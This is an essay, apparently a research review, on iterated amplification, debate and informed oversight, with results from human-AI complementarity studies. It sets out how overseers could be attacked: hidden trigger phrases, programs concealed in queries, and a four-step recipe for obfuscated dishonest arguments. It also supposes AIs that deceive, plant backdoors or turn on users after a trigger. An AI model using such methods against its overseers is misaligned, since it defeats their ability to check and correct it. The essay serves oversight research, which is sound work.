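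Christiano supposes that half the time, the person makes up a query, thinks about how to answer it, and picks one of the resulting subqueries. A subquery that could arise from many queries is therefore more likely to appear. For instance, someone might ask when an event happened in order to find out whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu.

If every query has *N* subqueries, each subquery receives at least 1/(2*N*) of the original query's probability, or 1/32 when there are 16 subqueries. In that case, a subquery is sure to be simpler than the original if the original accounts for less than 1/32 of the combined probability of all the queries that could have led to that subquery. Since 32 is 2⁵, this means the subquery has to leave out about five bits of information about the original.

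Suppose 64 equally likely queries, each with a complexity of 40 bits, could have led to the same subquery. The subquery is then at least 64/32 = 2 times as probable as any one of them, so its complexity is at most 39 bits. If only 16 queries could have led to it, this calculation no longer guarantees that the subquery is simpler than the original query. The guarantee therefore requires that a helper know too little about a subquery's purpose to guess the original query often. Armstrong worried about this kind of missing context.

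Repeated splitting eventually produces queries that nobody can simplify further. The plan works only if these queries are simpler than the simplest successful attack on a person. In that case, the group splits any query complex enough to contain an attack before anyone answers it. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on one member, so the next round can start with a system that is harder to attack.

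Christiano tried to estimate how hard a careful person is to attack. Someone who makes up a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 in a year, so ten people produce about two million. He suspected that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them at least ten to a thousand times as often as by making up queries at random. Developers could therefore test whether 100 million random queries are likely to include an attack. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million queries would contain no attack and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he didn't know where in between the danger would begin.

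These figures are about 27 and 100 bits. If only the lower one is safe, the pieces must be very simple, and Christiano described an overseer who could answer only the billion most common queries. Such an overseer would lack some human skills. Christiano also wrote that there was no way this measure of complexity was the right definition, and hoped that someone would find a better one.

### How meta-execution might protect the group

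Christiano proposed meta-execution, in which copies examine a query piece by piece through pointers. He considers a person who fails on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire" and doesn't know they have this weakness. The copy in charge would see something like "the sentence with list of words [x]" instead of the sentence itself. Here [x] points to other copies that have each seen one word and can answer questions about it. Together, the copies can work out that the sentence says someone is not doing some activity, without any of them reading the whole phrase.

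The danger is that a copy might later write the same phrase while describing the situation to another copy. Christiano suggests having copies choose their wording partly at random. An attacker would then have to create a situation in which the group is likely to produce the phrase by itself, which should be considerably harder than just sending it, especially if the phrase is unusual.

Persuasive arguments are more difficult, because somebody has to evaluate them. The group can ask whether a conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], and then examine how it reached its answer. If a bad argument exploits a weakness within one step, the group can split that step further. But the group could also find an argument convincing at first and again every time it checks its own reasoning. More rounds would never make such an argument harder to use, so it would obstruct security amplification.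 Christiano found it hard to imagine a plainly wrong argument with this property, and wasn't sure people should call an argument unreasonable if it survived every check.

I find this less reassuring than he did. A shared prejudice could also survive every check, because the copies would judge their own reasoning with the same prejudice.

Eric Langlois made a different objection in the comments on *Prize for probable problems*. He thought meta-execution was probably Turing complete, meaning it could carry out any computation given suitable input. Every copy might then handle its own piece correctly while the group as a whole ran a program that an attacker had hidden in the query. Langlois compared this to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker takes over a computer without adding any code, by making it run fragments of its existing software in a new order.

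Langlois acknowledged that being able to build such a group doesn't make every group vulnerable. A system can be very powerful and still treat a message as something to analyse rather than as instructions to follow. But he argued that systems become Turing complete by accident surprisingly often, and that it would be hard to stop a group that can answer general questions from becoming so. He credited William Saunders with the point that if each copy sees very little, the group may be worse at noticing a dangerous input. Limiting what each copy sees to make it safer could therefore make the group less safe.

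Christiano still considered the general approach plausible, but he later added a note to his account of security amplification saying that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A group can also be misled even when every member is honest and knows that something is wrong. Researchers found this problem while working on debate, where two AIs argue for different answers and a person judges between them. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described debate as closely related to iterated amplification. Both methods break a complicated claim into parts that a person can check.

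*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a few fatal errors in which neither debater knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

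One example uses RSA-2048, a huge product of two primes that is extremely hard to factor. An honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to locate a factor to know which. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the ranges until there are a thousand, and only one contains a factor, a judge who checks ten of them has a 1 percent chance of finding the error.

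This particular trick is easy to recognise, and Barnes and Christiano didn't expect it to cause real trouble. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. They describe a general recipe for constructing them:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a relevant claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50 percent likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
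3. Make sure the claim would help you if everyone accepted it, even if it is false.
4. Argue that the claim is true and supports your answer, then repeat the process.

A debater who does this many times will probably have plenty of false claims to rely on, but won't know which ones they are.

An honest argument can look much like a dishonest one. An expert may know an answer from long experience, but the only explanation a non-expert can follow may have hundreds of steps. In the experiments, debaters wrote about 30 steps of one honest argument and more than 20 of another, and both were still far from finished. Judges often had to be at least 99 percent sure of each step to reach the right verdict, because small doubts add up over a long argument. A judge who checks only a few steps will nearly always find them correct, whether the argument is honest or not.

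A person using amplification has the same problem. They can ask helpers whether each part of an answer is right, and the helpers can truthfully reply that it probably is. Adding copies doesn't help, because none of them can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can rely on an argument only if it is short enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They thought many important decisions had no argument of either kind.

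### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, Alice, gives an answer and splits the question into subclaims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and she gains points if she is right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

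Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob can tell which it is. Bob gives each claim a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a flaw the same way at the next level, he is off by about one point. She earns very little because she can't show that his doubts were unreasonable.

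The theorem says roughly that if both sides play their best, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly. It relies on several assumptions:

- The question splits repeatedly into a small, fixed number of subclaims, ending in ones that people judge correctly. The proof allows Bob's computation to grow in proportion to *q* times 8 to the power of *q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims. That is about 1,500 for three subclaims and 11 billion for ten.
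- An honest Alice can answer every subclaim she uses.
- Her argument is stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims can't make a large difference to the conclusion.
- Alice settles on a strategy first, and Bob then learns the best reply to it.

The guarantee is an average over many questions, so Alice can still be wrong on some of them. It also requires that the assumptions rarely fail. For arguments five levels deep with a stability of 4, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right more than 95 percent of the time only if the assumptions fail on at most about two questions in a million.

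To define stability, suppose that each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion then has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. (An earlier version of the theorem was mistaken because it defined stability differently, and three of the researchers corrected it.)

If 66 of the 99 studies of a drug found it effective, at least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most did. If each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, this practically never happens. If the errors always come 17 at a time, perhaps because the studies share a faulty method, it could happen almost 4 percent of the time. The stability is therefore about 4. If the conclusion depended on all 99 studies being right, the stability would be 99.

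Stability limits how quickly related errors can grow, but it doesn't make them shrink. With a stability of 4, an error can become four times as likely at each level and 1,024 times as likely after five levels. To keep the chance of a wrong conclusion below 1 percent in the worst case, people would have to be wrong about the simplest claims less than once in 100,000 times.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler set of rules for the same kind of question. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small mistakes. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, favoring the ones that matter most, and the debate continues on that subclaim. He needs to understand how the argument fits together, but doesn't have to know which parts are false.

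If Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug when most do not, Bob has at least a 26 percent chance of picking a false one at random from those 66. If she names only 50, a single false one is enough to mislead everyone, and Bob may have just a 2 percent chance of picking it. In general, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is the stability and *d* is the number of levels. With a stability of 4 and five levels, about 4,700 debates give him a 99 percent chance of catching it at least once. By comparison, checking every claim at the bottom of a five-level tree that splits 99 ways would take 9.5 billion judgements.

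These rules improve on the earlier ones because honesty is the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for individual judgements. The number of judgements needed grows in proportion to ρᵈ.

Both results are mathematical, and neither team trained AI debaters with its rules. The results also leave part of the original problem unsolved, because under both sets of rules Alice can't win with a long argument that collapses if any step is wrong, even when every step is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety. They suggest AIs could write machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

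A person using amplification could follow the same principle by asking helpers for several independent lines of evidence and rejecting any answer that depends on every helper being right. This would protect against many scattered mistakes. It would help less in deciding whether a plan to control a powerful AI is safe, because a single loophole that everyone has missed can make such a plan fail.

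## Can the person still judge an AI that knows more?

A loophole that reviewers miss in a plan is more dangerous if the AI that wrote the plan knows about it. In amplification, the person and their helpers decide which answers the next model learns to give. If the model knows something relevant that they don't, they may reward it for a bad answer.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Christiano imagined an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up many things the AI could do for them.

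### Informed oversight

To avoid this choice, the overseer has to find out everything the AI knows about how good its proposed action is. This is the problem of informed oversight. Suppose developers train a model to write original stories, and it copies one from an obscure novel. An overseer who is more intelligent than the model may still reward the story, because nobody can search every book to discover the copying that would reverse the verdict.

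If the overseer knows everything relevant, ordinary training should work. Let U(a) be how good an action *a* really is, and suppose the overseer rewards each action with its best estimate of U(a). Given two actions, a well-trained model picks the one with the higher reward, which is the one the overseer expects to be better. Anyone who trusts the overseer's estimates over both the model's and their own must then agree that the model chose well.

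The argument covers only situations like those in training. A model could behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, the huge number from the debate experiments, and then turn against its users. An overseer who knows everything the model knows today might not discover this, because the model may have no belief about what it will do then. Christiano suggests searching for descriptions of situations in which the model would misbehave, such as "someone has factored RSA-2048", without having to create those situations.

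### Ascription universality

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define the overseer that this argument needs. He calls the overseer A and the computation it has to judge C. A is a system that answers questions, such as a person with helpers, and C could be the training of a neural network. No fixed A can be better informed than every computation, because some computation will always be more sophisticated than A. He therefore lets A's resources depend on C, and wants the resulting overseer, A[C], to be only slightly more powerful than C. For example, a tree of people with a budget of 2*n* questions might be enough to judge a tree with a budget of *n*.

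The definition compares what A[C] believes with what C believes. We can find out what A[C] believes by asking it. C may not speak any language, or may not answer honestly, so Christiano allows many ways of working out its beliefs. For example, someone could watch a chess program, assume it is trying to win, and infer from its moves that it expects Black to win from a certain position. If a program prints 1 for a prime number and would have printed 0 for a composite number, we could say it knows the number is prime.

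A[C] has to do better than the beliefs that any reasonable method finds. A method isn't reasonable if it does the hard reasoning itself. A program that answers "yes" to everything will answer "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but nobody should credit it with knowing that.

"Better informed" can't mean more accurate on every question, because C will sometimes make a lucky guess. Christiano therefore defines it from the point of view of an observer. Let 𝔼 stand for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for those of A[C] and 𝔼² for those of C. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if

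𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every quantity X with a limited range and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. X could be 1 if a bridge falls down and 0 if it stands. Φ could be the fact that A[C] puts the chance of collapse at 2 percent and C puts it at 60 percent. The equation then requires the observer to answer 2 percent. Once the observer has heard from A[C], nothing they learn about C's opinion changes their mind. A is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C in this way for every computation C.

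Suppose C plans to trick its overseer by proposing a computer with a hidden backdoor. Let X be 1 if an attacker eventually takes over the computer. C might put the chance of this at 95 percent, while A[C], having examined the design, puts it at 1 percent. An observer who accepts that A[C] dominates C must also put it at 1 percent, even after hearing that C is plotting. Christiano argues that if the backdoor were going to work, A[C] would know about it. He argues that A[C] would also know about any predictable flaw in its own reasoning that a design exploits, such as a habit of overlooking certain consequences. In his view, if A[C] kept reasoning that way, it would in some sense endorse doing so.

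C could still succeed by luck if it relied on an assumption that A[C] considered silly but that turned out to be true. Developers who search through many computations might well find a lucky one. In that case, Christiano would apply the definition to the whole search, not just to the computation it found.

The equation describes complete trust in A[C] but doesn't justify it. An observer who falls for clever false arguments could satisfy it. Christiano thought the definition was good enough because people work on AI safety when they expect something bad to happen, and a method that removes this expectation addresses their reason for worrying. This is a sensible way to choose what to research, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to build the particle accelerator.

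The definition is also too strict because it requires A[C] to know everything the observer knows. If an observer tosses a coin and sees heads, their expectation for heads is 1, but A[C] hasn't seen the coin and assigns 0.5. The equation then fails because of a fact that has nothing to do with safety. A company's engineers could therefore be justified, given what they know, in trusting an overseer that their users have no reason to trust. Christiano hoped for a better definition based on when a belief is justified, but noted that philosophers had worked on similar problems for a long time without enough success.

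### Computations that are hard to keep up with

Many of Christiano's hard cases begin with a search for a program that predicts past data well. The easiest case is a program that reasons from assumptions, such as the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. A team that can see the same data can check that these assumptions explain it, conclude that they are probably true, and follow the program's reasoning from there.

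A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains facts about what they are doing, but only as the positions of atoms. The team needs a way to translate those positions into descriptions of what people are doing. It could try many translations and favour those that also explain facts it already knows.

Christiano also imagined a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers according to mathematical rules and reading the forecast from one cell. The other cells may reflect real facts about the economy, but nothing in the program shows which ones. He hoped that discovering what the cells mean would not be much harder than finding the program. He worried most about programs that work for no reason anyone can state. He also listed some practical versions of A[C], including HCH with tools for looking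 inside C, but didn't think any could plausibly be ascription universal without some additional mechanism.

Later attempts to make the idea precise have mostly exposed gaps. Hubinger pointed out that a model might contain the results of a search for ways to betray its users without performing the search. It would then behave like a lookup table, and few people would say that a lookup table believes anything. An overseer could know everything the finished model believes and still miss the danger, so it has to keep up with the whole training process.

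Another proposal drops the word "belief" and counts a system as knowing a fact only if the fact affects what the system does. This is easier to test in principle, but it needs a theory of cause and effect, which the proposal leaves for later.

The same proposal develops Christiano's idea of a filter for HCH. One team reads the record of how HCH reached an answer and looks for the best argument that something went wrong. Another team decides whether the argument is good enough to reject the answer. The teams do this three times and follow the majority. Suppose a computation goes wrong once in a million times, and a check that needs ten times as much work goes wrong once in 100,000 times. If the failures are independent, at least two of the three checks go wrong only about three times in ten billion. But copies of one person share weaknesses, so the real failure rate could be much higher. The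 filtering teams also have to be better informed than the team they check, which is the property researchers were trying to establish.

### Skills that nobody can take apart

A team may not even be able to use everything its members know, as Wei Dai argued with the example of translating French. Four helpers who each see one word of "Il pleut des cordes" can report that the words mean "it", "rains", "some" and "ropes". A translator who sees the whole sentence writes "It's pouring". A dictionary of idioms would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help the helpers judge whether a polite letter was really a threat.

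Christiano planned to split up such tasks anyway, so after enough rounds the system might know no French at all. He called the resulting system, which can answer only the billion most common questions, an impoverished overseer.

Christiano accepted this loss, but asked whether enough copies of the impoverished overseer could still reach any level of ability or would get stuck. A group that knows no French might work out that it should consult a grammar or a translator, and then store what it learns. Each outside source could also be used to manipulate the group. If the group could keep improving, the answers to those simple questions would form a small core for all reasoning. Developers could write them in an enormous table and get arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour by looking up enough entries, though Christiano offered no proof that a billion simple questions would be enough. He thought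 that if amplification worked, there was about a 50 percent chance that it would use a core researchers understood. Otherwise, it would use a messy one learned from people.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai asked what the group would contribute in that case. If the group gets its understanding of language from outside sources, its members do little more than follow literal instructions, and developers could train a model on those sources directly. Wei Dai also asked how amplification compared with more standard ways of learning values. Christiano replied that amplification might produce a model of the world that people can understand, since people would supply the reasoning that makes the model good. The model would still contain some unexplained regularities, such as "when X happens, Y seems to follow".

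An impoverished overseer can't be ascription universal from the point of view of the person it replaces, because that person knows things the overseer doesn't. Christiano considered judging the overseer from an equally impoverished point of view, but admitted that someone would then have to decide whether that point of view was good enough. A reader saw no reason to trust the perspective of someone who knew less than they did. Christiano answered that if people who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to do good, chemists should be fairly happy with it too. He accepted that the AI might cause a disaster that a chemist would have seen coming, but thought that on the whole chemists shouldn't expect a safety problem.

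The comparison with chemistry is a little too convenient, because an overseer can often manage without it. An overseer does need to sense when somebody is being evasive, and few people can explain how they do that.

### How often people catch what the AI misses

Nobody has tested whether an overseer is ascription universal, but researchers have tested something easier in three studies. They asked people and an AI the same questions, gave some of the people AI help, and measured whether a person and the AI together did better than either alone. In all three studies, they recruited members of the public online.

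*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a single task, checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were true, with an AI that could search the web. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) put 1,886 questions about expert knowledge, facts, long texts and deception to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It left out a set of 300 questions on which the model was almost perfect, and scored the methods on 952 of the rest. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on tasks that matter for oversight, such as spotting lies and unsafe plans. It compared 35,613 judgements from 416 people with those of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

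| Study | Questions | AI alone | People, by vote | Best use of both without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 952 | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 3,957 | 65.3% (Sonnet) | 62.5% | No gain on average |

The 0.4-point gain in Xu and colleagues' study amounts to about four questions out of 952, a difference far too small for a study of that size to detect reliably. The gain was small because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and because no one could tell which questions those were. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was a poor guide to when a person should take over.

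Shi and colleagues define two quantities. Ω is the share of questions that people get right and the AI gets wrong, and R is the share that the AI gets right and people get wrong. With Sonnet, Ω was 12.7 percent and R was 15.5 percent. A perfect referee, who always picked the right answer when either side had it, would add Ω to Sonnet's own score of 65.3 percent, for a total of 78.0 percent. In general, such a referee beats the better of the two sides by the smaller of Ω and R, which here is 12.7 points.

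The real referees were computer programs that used both sides' confidence, and they captured almost none of this. Across 260 combinations of task, model and method, they scored on average 0.3 points below the better side, even when the researchers picked the best rule for each combination afterwards. Sonnet's confidence was somewhat informative. It was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one about 73 percent of the time, but that wasn't enough to avoid overruling the AI when it was correct.

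Even so, people's mistakes differ from the AI's, which is encouraging. A perfect referee would do better choosing between answers from a person and one of the models than between answers from Sonnet and Gemini, which tended to fail on the same questions. But Shi and colleagues selected tasks that an AI often got wrong, so 12.7 percent isn't an estimate of how much people could add to AI in general.

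### Help that passes on the AI's mistakes

An amplified overseer has helpers, so results from people who had AI help are more relevant. Xu and colleagues tested such help on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. The model alone scored 37.7 percent, so the assisted people scored higher by less than one question out of 122.

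Most of the improvement came from accepting the model's correct answers. People gained 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. They tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. On tedious tasks, some used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

In another version, the model split each question into about nine subtasks and passed the ones it was unsure of to a person. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on factual questions that needed a web search. It lowered their accuracy by 41.7 points on a set of difficult science questions, though that figure is based on only a handful of questions. It made no difference on any of the three tests of detecting deception.

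The model had split up the wrong question. Shown a conversation in which an AI gave gardening advice, it produced subtasks about gardening, and none of them covered whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. The people could have answered every subtask correctly without ever considering that. As in the railway example, where nobody asked about bus routes, the omission didn't make any step fail. The result shows that people can't detect deception when the subtasks leave it out, but it isn't evidence that splitting up the task always prevents them from detecting it.

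Shi and colleagues tried to fix both kinds of help. They showed three candidate answers in random order and hid the model's confidence, so that people wouldn't just pick the answer the model rated highest. For subtasks, they had the model state the overall objective and explain how each subtask contributed to it. The table shows how often people answered correctly when the model they were compared with was wrong.

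| Help | Without help | With help | All questions, without help | All questions, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

The subtasks made people slightly more accurate overall but cut their corrections by about 40 percent. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have approved the change and trained the new model on answers that repeated more of the old model's errors. Shared errors of this kind did the most damage in self-training.

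The study's design may explain some of the drop. On one set of questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96 percent of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its work. The helpers also couldn't search the web, while the models that people were compared with could on two of the eight sets. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't prove the help caused the drop.

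Jain and colleagues got a better result by showing people less of the AI's output. The AI decided alone when its confidence was above 62 percent, which left 280 sentences for people. On these, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, and the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3 percent of the time. The researchers then tried nine kinds of help. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did much better on sentences it had judged correctly and significantly worse on those it had misjudged. When they saw only search results and quotations, individual accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the AI was right and didn't fall where it was wrong. With this help, people and the AI together reached 91.3 percent accuracy.

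This was possible because the AI's confidence on this task was a good guide to its accuracy, and people could check a quotation for themselves. But in Xu and colleagues' deception tests, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. For many questions about an AI's intentions, there is also no web page to quote.

Part of the rise to 91.3 percent may be due to practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. By the last round, individuals without help had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent across all the sentences. By then the quotations no longer made a difference, and the full explanation with verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

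These studies are a limited guide to amplification because their participants worked quickly on unfamiliar questions with one round of help, whereas Christiano's overseer would be a careful person with many helpers and a whole day. But those helpers are copies of the previous model, and the overseer relies on them for nearly everything. If people stop correcting errors after seeing three suggested answers, they may not correct them after seeing 300 either.

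### What is left for the person to do

People will probably contribute less and less on questions of fact as AI improves, but they may still be useful for ruling out wrong answers. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. The researchers assign one answer option to each specialist, pick a specialist at random for each question, and ask only whether that specialist's option is correct.

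Suppose each question has K options, and the AI avoids the option that a specialist has ruled out in a fraction *q* of cases. Its accuracy is then about

(K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and *q* = 0.9, this gives 70 percent, because an AI that is wrong 30 percent of the time picks the ruled-out option in a third of those cases. At that accuracy, developers need nearly four times as many of these judgements as they would full answers. Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to choose between designs for an AI system, and the system improved. The method needs a list of options that includes the right one, and specialists who are reliable about their own field. It measures average accuracy, so it wouldn't expose an AI that deceived people once in a million answers.

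Judging values looks like a safer role for people. Jain and colleagues argue that people are more accurate than AI about their own preferences by definition, and that an AI can't work out what they want in completely new situations without asking. That gives people the final say, but the help they receive can still affect their judgement. In Shi and colleagues' study, AI help made people readier to call a plan safe. Unaided people correctly judged 89.7 percent of detailed unsafe plans. The figure fell to 81.2 percent with candidate answers from the AI and to 84.9 percent with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

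The person's remaining role, and the one Christiano's proposal depends on most, is to organise the work. The person decides what to ask, what each helper needs to know, and whether the replies answer the original question. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested this, because in both studies the AI divided the task and people filled in the gaps. The gardening example suggests that people could help here, since a person looking for deception would be unlikely to forget to ask about it. But in the version of amplification that Christiano and colleagues built, a second model also learns to choose the subquestions, so the person would have to keep checking how that model divides the work.

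The person may also need to do part of the job before the helpers begin. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice. For the particle accelerator, before reading the AI's argument, the person could write down which failures would be unacceptable and what evidence would rule them out. The person still might not follow the physics, but the AI would have to answer questions it hadn't chosen.
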